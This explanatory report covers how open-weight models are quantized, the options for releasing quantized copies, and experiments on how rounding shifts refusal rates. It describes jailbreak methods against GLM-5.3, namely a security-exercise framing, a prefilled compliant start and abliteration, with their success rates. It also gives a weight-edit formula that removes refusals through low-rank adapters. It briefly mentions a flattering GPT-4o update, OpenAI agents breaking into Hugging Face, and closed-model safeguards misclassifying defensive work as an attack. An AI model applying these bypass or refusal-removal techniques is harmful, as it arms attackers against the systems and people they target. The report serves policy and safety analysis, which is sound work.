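# Choosing which quantized versions of open-weight AI models to release

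## What quantization is and what there is to decide

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Quantization stores those weights in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster, but it introduces a small error in nearly every weight. People who run a chat model on a laptop or phone usually run a quantized copy. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the common situation in which the developer tests the model at full precision but users receive a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command.

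When NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face (a site where people share model files) listed 634 quantized versions of the model. NVIDIA's version alone was downloaded about 1.57 million times in a month. The 634 versions differ in size, method and sometimes behaviour.

### Rounding a group of weights

A language model calculates its output from stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 27 billion of them in 64 layers. Training sets each weight to a value such as 0.1132, and precision is the number of bits used to store it. The usual format has 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16.

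Sixteen values would be far too few for the whole model, so the software takes the weights in small groups and gives each group a scale of its own. The documentation of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, gives the rule in full. For 4 bits it comes to this, where max and min are the largest and smallest weights in the group:

    scale            s = (max − min) / 15
    code             q = round((w − min) / s)
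    restored weight    = s × q + min

The divisor is 15 because sixteen evenly spaced values have fifteen gaps between them. For *b* bits, it is 2^b − 1. The file stores the codes (whole numbers from 0 to 15), along with one scale and one minimum per group. When the model runs, the software uses the third line to recover approximate weights.

For example, a group with the four weights −0.30, −0.08, 0.11 and 0.45 has a range of 0.75, so its scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

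| Weight | (w − min) / s | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.08 | 4.4 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

No error can exceed half the scale, here 0.025. But the scale depends on the most extreme weights in the group. If the last weight changes from 0.45 to 1.95, the scale triples to 0.15. The two middle weights, though unchanged, are then restored as −0.15 and 0.15, with errors of 0.07 and 0.04. Groups are kept small because an outlier makes the rounding coarser for every weight in its group.

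### Bits per weight, and memory

Smaller groups take more space because every group has its own scale and minimum. MLX stores these two numbers in the same format as the original weights, normally 16 bits each, which adds 32 bits per group. In a 4-bit format with groups of 64 weights, the codes take 64 × 4 = 256 bits and the total is 288, or 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the codes take 128 bits and the total is 160, or 5.0 bits per weight. An 8-bit format with groups of 64 takes 8.5 bits per weight.

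Memory then follows from one multiplication. Bits per weight, times the number of weights, divided by eight, gives bytes. For a model with 27 billion parameters:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | a data-centre card such as NVIDIA's 80 GB H100 |
| 8.5 | about 29 GB | a single 48 GB professional card |
| 4.5 | about 15 GB | a 24 GB desktop card such as NVIDIA's RTX 3090 |

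The first and last rows agree with *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025), which reports that the weights of Google's own 27-billion-parameter model shrink from 54 GB to 14.1 GB and then fit on an RTX 3090. The middle row agrees with BestHub's *Qwen3.6-27B Open‑Source*, which puts an 8-bit copy on one 48 GB card. All these figures are for the weights alone. A running model also needs memory for the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far that grows with the length of the text, so a card that only just holds the weights is too small in practice.

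Quantized models also generate text faster. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generates about 29 tokens (word pieces) per second at 16 bits and about 72 in a common 4-bit version, according to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool. Much local use of models depends on llama.cpp, which is free software for running them on ordinary computers.

Actual file sizes are close to the calculated ones, with some exceptions. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists several versions of Qwen3.8-27B, including an 8-bit one at 29.05 GB, a 4-bit one at 17.56 GB and the smallest at 7.27 GB. The 4-bit file is larger than 15 GB because it averages a little over five bits per weight. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that one file can mix several precisions, and that a good mixture greatly reduces rounding error while making the file only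 slightly larger.

So the number in a version's name is only a rough guide to the file's size. *Qwen3.8 27B FP8 dynamic*, an 8-bit version from a community uploader, takes about 37 GB because some 18 GB of its weights stay at 16 bits. NVIDIA describes its Qwen3.6 version as a reduction from 16 bits to 4, which would make the file a quarter of the size, but gives the saving as roughly 2.5 times. Anyone comparing two versions, or writing a rule about "4-bit models", has to check the bits per weight and which parts of the model the uploader did not quantize.

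### Methods and formats

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without further training. It needs only the published files and modest hardware. It takes one command in llama.cpp, whose developers also run GGUF-my-repo, a web page where users can make a quantized version with no setup.

Quantization-aware training takes more work. At each step the software rounds the weights, runs the model with the rounded values, measures how far the output is from a target and corrects the unrounded weights. A rounding function is flat between jumps and has no usable slope to guide the correction, so the software passes the correction through the rounding step unchanged. Over many steps the weights settle at values where rounding does little damage. For Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, this was a short fine-tune, typically of 5,000 steps, and according to the *Gemma 3 Technical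 Report* (2025) the target was the unquantized model's probabilities for each next word. Yvinec and Culliton reported that the training made the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after 4-bit rounding 54 percent smaller.

*LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle way, quantization-aware distillation, in which a finished model goes through a brief recovery phase and learns from its unquantized original or a larger model from the same family. About 100 million tokens of text were enough, and more text brought only marginal gains. The recovery phase could use the original training data because the model, Apertus, was trained on data that is public. Many open-weight developers keep their training data private, which gives them an advantage in this kind of work that third-party uploaders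 cannot easily match. Google partly remedies this by sharing the specially trained weights before rounding, alongside its finished 4-bit files, so that others can convert them (*Gemma 4 QAT models*).

Method and format are separate, although people use the names loosely. AWQ and GPTQ are post-training methods that run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to decide how to round its weights. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for that text by scaling them up before rounding. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel part of the error already made. In Kaya's experiments, AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding all produced files in the same 4-bit format, with groups of 64. The files have the same 4.5 bits per weight but contain different numbers. The uploader chooses the sample text; NVIDIA used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* along with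 a set of its own training conversations.

GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, supports several levels of precision. In the label Q4_K_M, 4 is the nominal number of bits, K denotes a family of mixed-precision recipes, and M denotes the medium recipe in that family. The measured bits per weight on the Llama model mentioned above are higher than the nominal numbers, at 4.89 for Q4_K_M, 8.50 for Q8_0, and 2.00 for IQ1_S, the lowest level.

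The remaining formats are floating-point. Their values lie close together near zero and further apart away from it. FP8 uses eight bits per number, and one common layout has a sign bit, four bits for the magnitude and three for the digits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) calls it near-lossless. MXFP4 uses four bits, and *CertiSum* (2026) lists its possible values as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two, so the average is 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, uses the same sixteen codes with blocks of 16 and a finer scale, and averages 4.5 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains that smaller blocks help because fewer weights span a narrower range and so fit the available values better. Recent NVIDIA and AMD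 chips can multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, whereas llama.cpp converts the codes back into ordinary numbers first.

Two valid 4-bit formats can produce different errors for every one of the four sample weights. In MXFP4, with a shared scale of 1/16, the weights round to −0.25, −0.094, 0.125 and 0.375. In the integer format, they rounded to −0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.45.

### Refusal and its removal

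Most of those errors don't harm a model's general ability, which is why quantization is popular. The open question for release decisions is how these errors affect behaviour that the developer deliberately trained in. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A higher rate of refusal across all requests doesn't prove that a model is safer, since it can also refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story.

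Quantization can raise or lower how often a model refuses requests as a side effect, as Kaya found in two of three small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found versions that refused less often while their scores for general quality held steady. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also deliberately make it seldom refuse, either by further training or by editing the weights directly. Uploaders call one form of this editing "abliteration", and some distinguish it from compression. In *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*, for example, huginnfork describes a planned version as plain quantization with no abliteration or fine-tuning. One file can combine quantization with deliberate removal, so if a quantized version answers everything, its precision label doesn't show whether rounding weakened the refusals or somebody removed them.

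### Who decides, and between what

Five kinds of party have a say in which quantized versions are released. The original developer trained the model and first published its weights. An uploader is anyone else who makes and publishes a quantized version, from a hobbyist to a large company. NVIDIA, for example, is the original developer of its own models but an uploader when it publishes quantized versions of Alibaba's. A platform, such as Hugging Face or Ollama, hosts or distributes the files. A deployer uses a particular version, in a product or on a private machine. A regulator is a public body with legal authority over any of the others.

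On a model-hosting platform, it is easy to mistake another uploader's version of a model for the developer's. Qwen publishes an official FP8 version of Qwen3.8-27B. Unsloth, a company that supplies many quantized files, publishes *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, which has the same name as the official version except for the account in front of it. huginnfork's planned version has nearly the same name too. *Qwen3.8 27B FP8 dynamic* states plainly that it is a community version, not an official Qwen release. This disclosure is good practice, but voluntary.

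For each version the options are these:

| Choice | What it involves | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Anyone may download the file | Developer or uploader |
| Publish with a warning | The file comes with a notice of its known or untested faults | Developer or uploader; a platform may add its own notice |
| Gate access | Users accept terms, identify themselves or wait for approval before they download | Developer or uploader, with tools from the platform |
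| Replace with a repaired version | A corrected file takes the place of a faulty one | Whoever published the file |
| Withhold | The file never appears, or the platform takes it down | Developer, uploader or platform |
| Release only a quantized version | The full-precision weights stay private | Original developer |

A deployer has a narrower choice, which version to run, and a regulator can require or forbid some of the options in the table.

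Warnings vary in how informative they are. FriendliAI hosts the description of one quantized copy of Qwen3.8-27B, which includes benchmark tables taken from Qwen. A notice above the tables explains that the Qwen team measured those scores on the original 16-bit weights, so they do not describe the compressed copy. Without such a notice, a reader could easily assume that they do. NVIDIA tested its own Qwen3.6 version against an 8-bit copy on nine benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, but it lists no test of refusal. A deployer who picks that version therefore has to find out about its refusals separately.

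If a developer publishes a model's 16-bit weights but withholds the 4-bit version, an uploader can still make that version from the published weights. If the developer releases only a quantized version, others can't recover the original weights, because rounding discards information. In the worked example, the code 4 could have come from any weight between −0.125 and −0.075, and nobody can work out from the file which one it was. Others can still run the quantized model, retrain it or compress it again, but according to llama.cpp's documentation, rounding already rounded weights can reduce quality severely compared with starting from 16 bits.

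## What withholding one version can and cannot prevent

Once a developer has published a model's full-precision weights, anyone with enough storage and memory can make a 4-bit version, often with a single command. If the developer withholds its own 4-bit file, people will find a different copy first, but they can still do the same things with the model.

Plain rounding takes few computing resources because it needs only one group of weights at a time, so a converter can process the file in pieces. AWQ and GPTQ need more computing power, and quantization-aware training needs more still. Outsiders may therefore struggle to match a carefully made 4-bit version that a developer withholds, but the developer can't prevent them from making a rough one.

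### Four release sets

A developer can publish full precision only, full precision with official quantized versions, quantized versions only, or no weights at all.

| Release set | What an ordinary user probably runs | What a determined misuser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision only | An uploader's quantized version, unless their hardware holds the original | Quantize, retrain or edit the original weights |
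| Full precision plus official quantized versions | Often the official quantized version | Quantize, retrain or edit the original weights |
| Quantized only | The official quantized version, or a conversion of it | Retrain or edit the quantized weights |
| Neither | The developer's hosted service, if it has one | Try to jailbreak the hosted service |

If a developer releases the full-precision weights, withholding official quantized versions does not limit the options of people who want to misuse the model. It does affect who made, and perhaps tested, the copy that other users run.

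Only withholding every version keeps the weights away from misusers, and it also stops everyone else from running the model on their own machines. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, describes an intermediate step called hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can then watch for misuse and cut off access, which it can't do after a download.

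### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

A quantized version can lead to harm by accident or through deliberate misuse. In the accidental case, someone runs a copy without knowing that it is less safe than the original. For example, a company might build a support service for vulnerable people on a 4-bit copy, relying on safety tests that the developer ran at 16 bits. In the deliberate case, someone wants harmful answers and looks for a model that will give them.

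Deliberate misusers don't need rounding errors to weaken a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off the filters around a model, and that enough further training can undo any safeguard inside it. Many misusers don't have to do this themselves. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals have been removed, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That count shows how easy these models are to find, but not how many people use them for harm.

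For accidental harm, a simple formula gives the effect of withholding a version:

    change in accidental harm = users moved to another version × difference in harm per user

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people would use a developer's 4-bit version, and that each would receive an average of 0.05 harmful answers a year without seeking them, compared with 0.02 from the 8-bit version. If the developer withholds the 4-bit version, 40,000 of these people switch to the 8-bit version and 60,000 use a 4-bit version uploaded by someone else.

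| Uploader's 4-bit version | Change among the 40,000 | Change among the 60,000 | Total change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As faulty as the official one (0.05) | 40,000 × −0.03 = −1,200 | 60,000 × 0 = 0 | 1,200 fewer harmful answers |
| Worse than the official one (0.08) | 40,000 × −0.03 = −1,200 | 60,000 × 0.03 = +1,800 | 600 more harmful answers |

So withholding can lead to more harmful answers if the copies that replace the official one are worse. Fewer people may also be able to move to 8 bits than the 40,000 assumed, because those who chose 4 bits to fit a 27-billion-parameter model on their desktop card can't run the 8-bit version on it. If the developer instead repaired the 4-bit version to the 8-bit level and all 100,000 people used it, there would be 3,000 fewer harmful answers a year.

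Withholding the 4-bit version would probably prevent almost no harm from determined misusers. They can find another 4-bit copy or make their own, so almost none of them would switch to the 8-bit version. Any who did could remove its refusals too, so the difference in harm per user is also small. A single misuser could do enormous damage, so deterring even a few might matter. But those few would have to be capable of carrying out a serious attack with a model's help, yet unable to find or make a compressed file.

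### What is at stake with GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026, shows how serious deliberate misuse could become. In September, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The assessment found that, without human help, the model can build complete exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to attack a system. Anthropic had seen this ability five months earlier in its own Claude Mythos Preview, and had restricted that model's release to give trusted defenders a head start.

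GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored close together in tests reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 built full exploits against the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4, Mythos Preview in 6, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. The two-task difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them.

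GLM-5.3 does refuse blunt requests to attack a critical system, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the three methods:

| Method | How often GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | 64 percent |
| Write the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92 percent |
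| Edit the refusals out of the weights (abliteration) | 100 percent |

The editing took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2 and 12 percent after it. The edited model did no worse on science questions.

Fasano and colleagues report that none of these attacks succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. But Vonk points out that outsiders can't attempt the second and third through Claude's paid service. The comparison therefore depends partly on who can access the weights, not only on how well each company trained its model to refuse. Vonk also notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the case against open weights, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor.

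Other testers support the finding on capability, though they place the model further behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also saw it succeed at multistage attacks.

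None of the three methods depends on the model's precision. A group that will spend $1,200 to remove refusals won't give up because an official 4-bit file is missing, and it may not have to spend anything. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

### Friction, hardware and trust

Withholding a version might still matter, because many people take the first suitable file they find and small obstacles put them off. The downloads of NVIDIA's Qwen3.6-27B copy show that a prominent publisher can reach a large audience, but they don't show what those people would have done if NVIDIA had published nothing. Some would have given up, and others would have picked one of the hundreds of other versions.

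Withholding one quantized version mostly deters people who don't care much which copy they get, and they are the ones at risk of accidental harm. It does much less to deter misusers. Casper and colleagues argue that practical defences against tampering can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous. By that standard, withholding a quantized file is a very weak defence.

The hardware objection is stronger for very large models. Few people have the terabytes of storage needed to convert a model with trillions of parameters, or the cluster of data-centre machines needed to check that the result works. But one well-equipped uploader is enough, because everyone else can download the result. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and an uploader has already published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which shrinks it to about two and a half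 bits per weight. The uploader asks for donations towards storage costs so that the files can stay free for people without large GPU budgets.

People also trust a file more when it carries the developer's name. If a developer publishes a poor 4-bit version, they may assume that it behaves like the model in the published tests, so a developer that can't vouch for a version has good reason to keep its name off it. But when no official version exists, users have to trust a stranger. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give individual contributors more chances to slip in harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). On balance, concern for users' trust is a reason for the developer to release a version it has tested, or to warn clearly about untested ones. Withholding the developer's name does little to stop misusers, who don't need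 its endorsement.

### Releasing only a quantized version

A developer that wants more control could keep the full-precision weights private and publish only a quantized version. Nobody could then recover the exact original weights, but people could still modify the model, because retraining doesn't require full precision and can be done in 4 bits.

QLoRA, a common method for this, leaves the 4-bit weights as they are and trains a small correction beside them. If W is a table of restored weights and x is the input to that part of the model, the output changes from Wx to

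    (W + BA)x

where A and B are two much thinner tables of higher-precision numbers. For a square table with 5,120 rows, W has about 26.2 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, they contain 163,840 numbers between them, or 0.6 percent as many. Training changes only those numbers, so it needs far less memory than ordinary retraining, and nobody has to round W again.

The same structure can hold an edit that removes refusals. Thinking Machines cites research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works through a text. If r is a column of numbers of length one that points in that direction, and rᵀ is the same column written as a row, the edit is

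    W − r(rᵀW)

The part after the minus sign is one column multiplied by one row, so B can hold it with one column and A with one row, and the 4-bit codes don't change. Anthropic's bill for GLM-5.3 suggests that a good edit to a very large model takes much more work than this formula implies. But most of that work goes into finding the edit, and 4-bit weights are no obstacle to applying it.

Someone could also expand the 4-bit codes into ordinary 16-bit numbers and edit those. The expanded model would keep the rounding error and take up more memory, and compressing it again could add a second error. These drawbacks reduce quality and convenience for legitimate uploaders as well as misusers. For example, an uploader who wants to make a good 8-bit copy no longer has the best version to start from.

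So a quantized-only release does little to prevent misuse, though it may reduce accidental harm. If the developer runs its safety tests on the file it publishes, the results apply to the copy that many people run. Kimi K3 comes close to this arrangement. Moonshot trained it to work with rounded weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards, and published it in the 4-bit format MXFP4. Users can still convert it further, as the 2.5-bit version shows, and Moonshot's tests don't cover those converted versions.

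### When compression widens access

Compression lets more people run a model only if it makes the model fit on hardware that more people have. For example, reducing a 27-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 4.5 lets it fit on a desktop graphics card, so many more people can run it at home.

At 4.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take about 1.6 TB, roughly a hundred times as much as the smaller model. Thunder Compute, a cloud computing vendor, lists the published model at 1.56 TB and says that running it takes a cluster of several machines. At 2.5 bits per weight, the model would still take 875 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight 80 GB cards. Further compression makes the cluster smaller and cheaper to rent, but the model still doesn't fit on a desktop computer. Thunder Compute advises most teams to use a hosted service, where the provider chooses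 the precision.

Kimi K3's design doesn't remove this problem. Moonshot's model description, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It selects 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, each time. This reduces calculation, but the next token may need different experts, so the system has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters available.

A model's size is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to make a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing that would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. If a model with such abilities fits on a desktop graphics card at 4 bits, compressing it also makes it available to more people who would misuse it. The developer has to consider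 this before publishing the weights at any precision, because others can then make the 4-bit copy themselves.

### Irreversibility and added risk

A company that runs a model on its own servers can undo a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company can stop distributing but can't remove from other people's machines.

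The same limit applies to a faulty quantized version. If the publisher replaces the file, new users get the repaired copy, but people who already downloaded the old one keep it unless they update.

A developer can release a model later but can't take a release back. This is usually a reason to wait, and a strong one for delaying the first release of the weights. Z.ai says it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was also giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. But the refusals Z.ai had built in by the end of the delay could still be removed.

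The case for delaying a quantized version is much weaker when the full-precision model is already public, because the developer can't undo that release. The remaining, narrower risk is that a faulty quantized copy causes accidental harm. A short delay for testing can reduce that risk, but other people may upload their own quantized versions in the meantime.

The risk that a release adds also depends on what people can already download. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models to decide whether to publish it. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained variants of the model to comply with harmful requests. In the weapons and hacking tests, even these variants added no capability beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, since a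 model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals.

By this measure, the original release of GLM-5.3 added a good deal. Two other prominent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the test of program control where GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. CAISI also found a gap on ExploitBench, the test that uses Chrome's JavaScript engine. It gave Kimi K3 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2, and later gave GLM-5.3 61.1 percent.

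Comparisons with closed models instead help estimate how long defenders have before similar abilities become available to everyone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

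An official 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 would add much less to deliberate misuse than the original release did, because the weights and modified copies are already public. It could also help defenders who have less hardware. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

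However, each release raises the baseline for measuring the next one's added risk, so a series of developers could each truthfully report a small addition while the total risk grew large. Quantized versions can add up in a similar way. The first copy that fits on a desktop graphics card may greatly widen access to a model, while the hundredth adds almost nothing, and the original developer may have published neither.

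## Experiments on refusing harmful requests

Withholding or repairing a quantized version can prevent accidental harm only if rounding has made that version less safe than the original. To test this, researchers give both versions the same harmful requests, label each reply as a refusal or an answer, and compare the refusal rates. They report a drop from 90 to 80 percent as 10 percentage points, or "points" for short. Some quantized versions refuse far less often than the original, many refuse about as often, and a few refuse more.

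### No method is safest for every model

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, one of the widest comparisons, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized versions of four models and found that no method was consistently the safest. In an earlier edition of the study, which covered two models, the ranking of methods changed from one model to the other. The researchers compiled 1,067 questions that a cautious model would probably decline, and an AI judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

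| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Mistral 7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK leaves the most influential weights unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# replace small groups of weights with the nearest entry from a shared list. At 4 bits, QUIK was the best of the three methods for Llama and the worst for Mistral, where it lowered the safety score by about 8 points. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model less safe, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM version scored higher than its 4-bit QuIP# version.

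Five linguists also read replies from some of the Llama versions. They marked 7.4 percent as unsafe at full precision, 7.8 percent with 4-bit QUIK and 13.5 percent with 2-bit QuIP#. Even 2-bit quantization did much less damage than deliberately removing the refusals from a full-precision copy, which raised the rate to 37.0 percent. The AI judge agreed with the linguists on 92 percent of replies, which gives some support to the many results based on the judge alone.

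Multiple-choice tests were a poor substitute for reading replies. On SafetyBench, where a model picks the safest of several answers, the ordinary Llama model and the copy without refusals both scored 73.9 percent. Since the test missed the removal of refusals, it would probably also miss a slight weakening of them.

*Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a repair method, reports that every quantization technique tested reduced safety, and that post-training methods reduced it more than quantization-aware training. In later experiments, some quantized versions refused more often than their originals, so this result doesn't hold for every model.

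### Losses that quality scores miss

Before uploaders publish a version, they often check that it still writes well and answers questions correctly. Kadadekar tested whether that check can replace a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, at as many as seven GGUF levels each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ versions. Each combination answered 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The safety prompts included harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set, as well as jailbreaks.

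Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality improves or stays within 2 points of the original while refusal falls by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed the limit on quality. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which estimates how closely a reply matches the meaning of a reference answer.

| Model | Version | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
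|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

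Compression is unlikely to have improved a model by 8 points, so the largest gains probably reflect quirks of the measure. But an uploader who relied on that score would have approved a version that had lost most of its refusals.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are in the table. Two more, made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. By elimination, the only two that Kadadekar didn't reject were the versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

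The GGUF versions did much better, at least down to Q4_K_M:

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

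The last column uses an AI judge's labels, whereas the table of hidden dangers uses a separate direct measure of refusal, so the figures don't match. On the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S version changed by as much as 10 points, so the one listed as a hidden danger would not have qualified. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses, however, exceed 50 points on both measures.

Refusal barely changed at Q4_K_M, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six versions at that level after the full set of checks. Kadadekar therefore treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level that needs only a review, and recommends direct safety tests for every lower level and for all AWQ and GPTQ versions.

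A better quality measure might not solve the problem. Kadadekar paired every measure of quality with every measure of safety, making 36 pairs, and compared how the two changed as each model's precision fell. In every pair, some models became safer as quality rose and others became less safe. For BERTScore and refusal, three of the six models went in each direction.

The study has no human labels. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge on 89.9 percent of them, and none of the ten versions in the table changed category. Both judges could still mislabel the same kinds of replies, such as those that open with a warning and then give the harmful content.

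### Opposite shifts in two small models

A gap between two refusal rates can arise by chance, because many requests are borderline for a model. To measure this chance variation, Kaya tested an 8-bit version of each model alongside the 4-bit one. The 8-bit versions predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they worded most replies differently, and the judge's label changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall refusal rates moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A few examples of a quantized model answering requests that the original refused are therefore weak evidence that it has become less safe.

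Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the main 4-bit versions used plain rounding with groups of 64. In one test, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued from there. In another, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the start. A third test used harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table shows the change from full precision to 4 bits.

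| Model | Harmful replies after a compliant start | Compliance with jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless, jailbreak-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Only the 6.2-point increase for Qwen2.5-3B and the 10.3-point drop for Llama-3.2-3B passed the main tests that Kaya specified in advance.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreaks at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 95 percent interval for the drop is 6.2 to 14.0 points. But the 4-bit version also refused 15.2 percent of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, up from 9.5 percent, while its refusals of plainly worded safe questions hardly changed. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written like jailbreaks, but no better at detecting harm. The evidence for this is weaker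 than for the main result because Kaya hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

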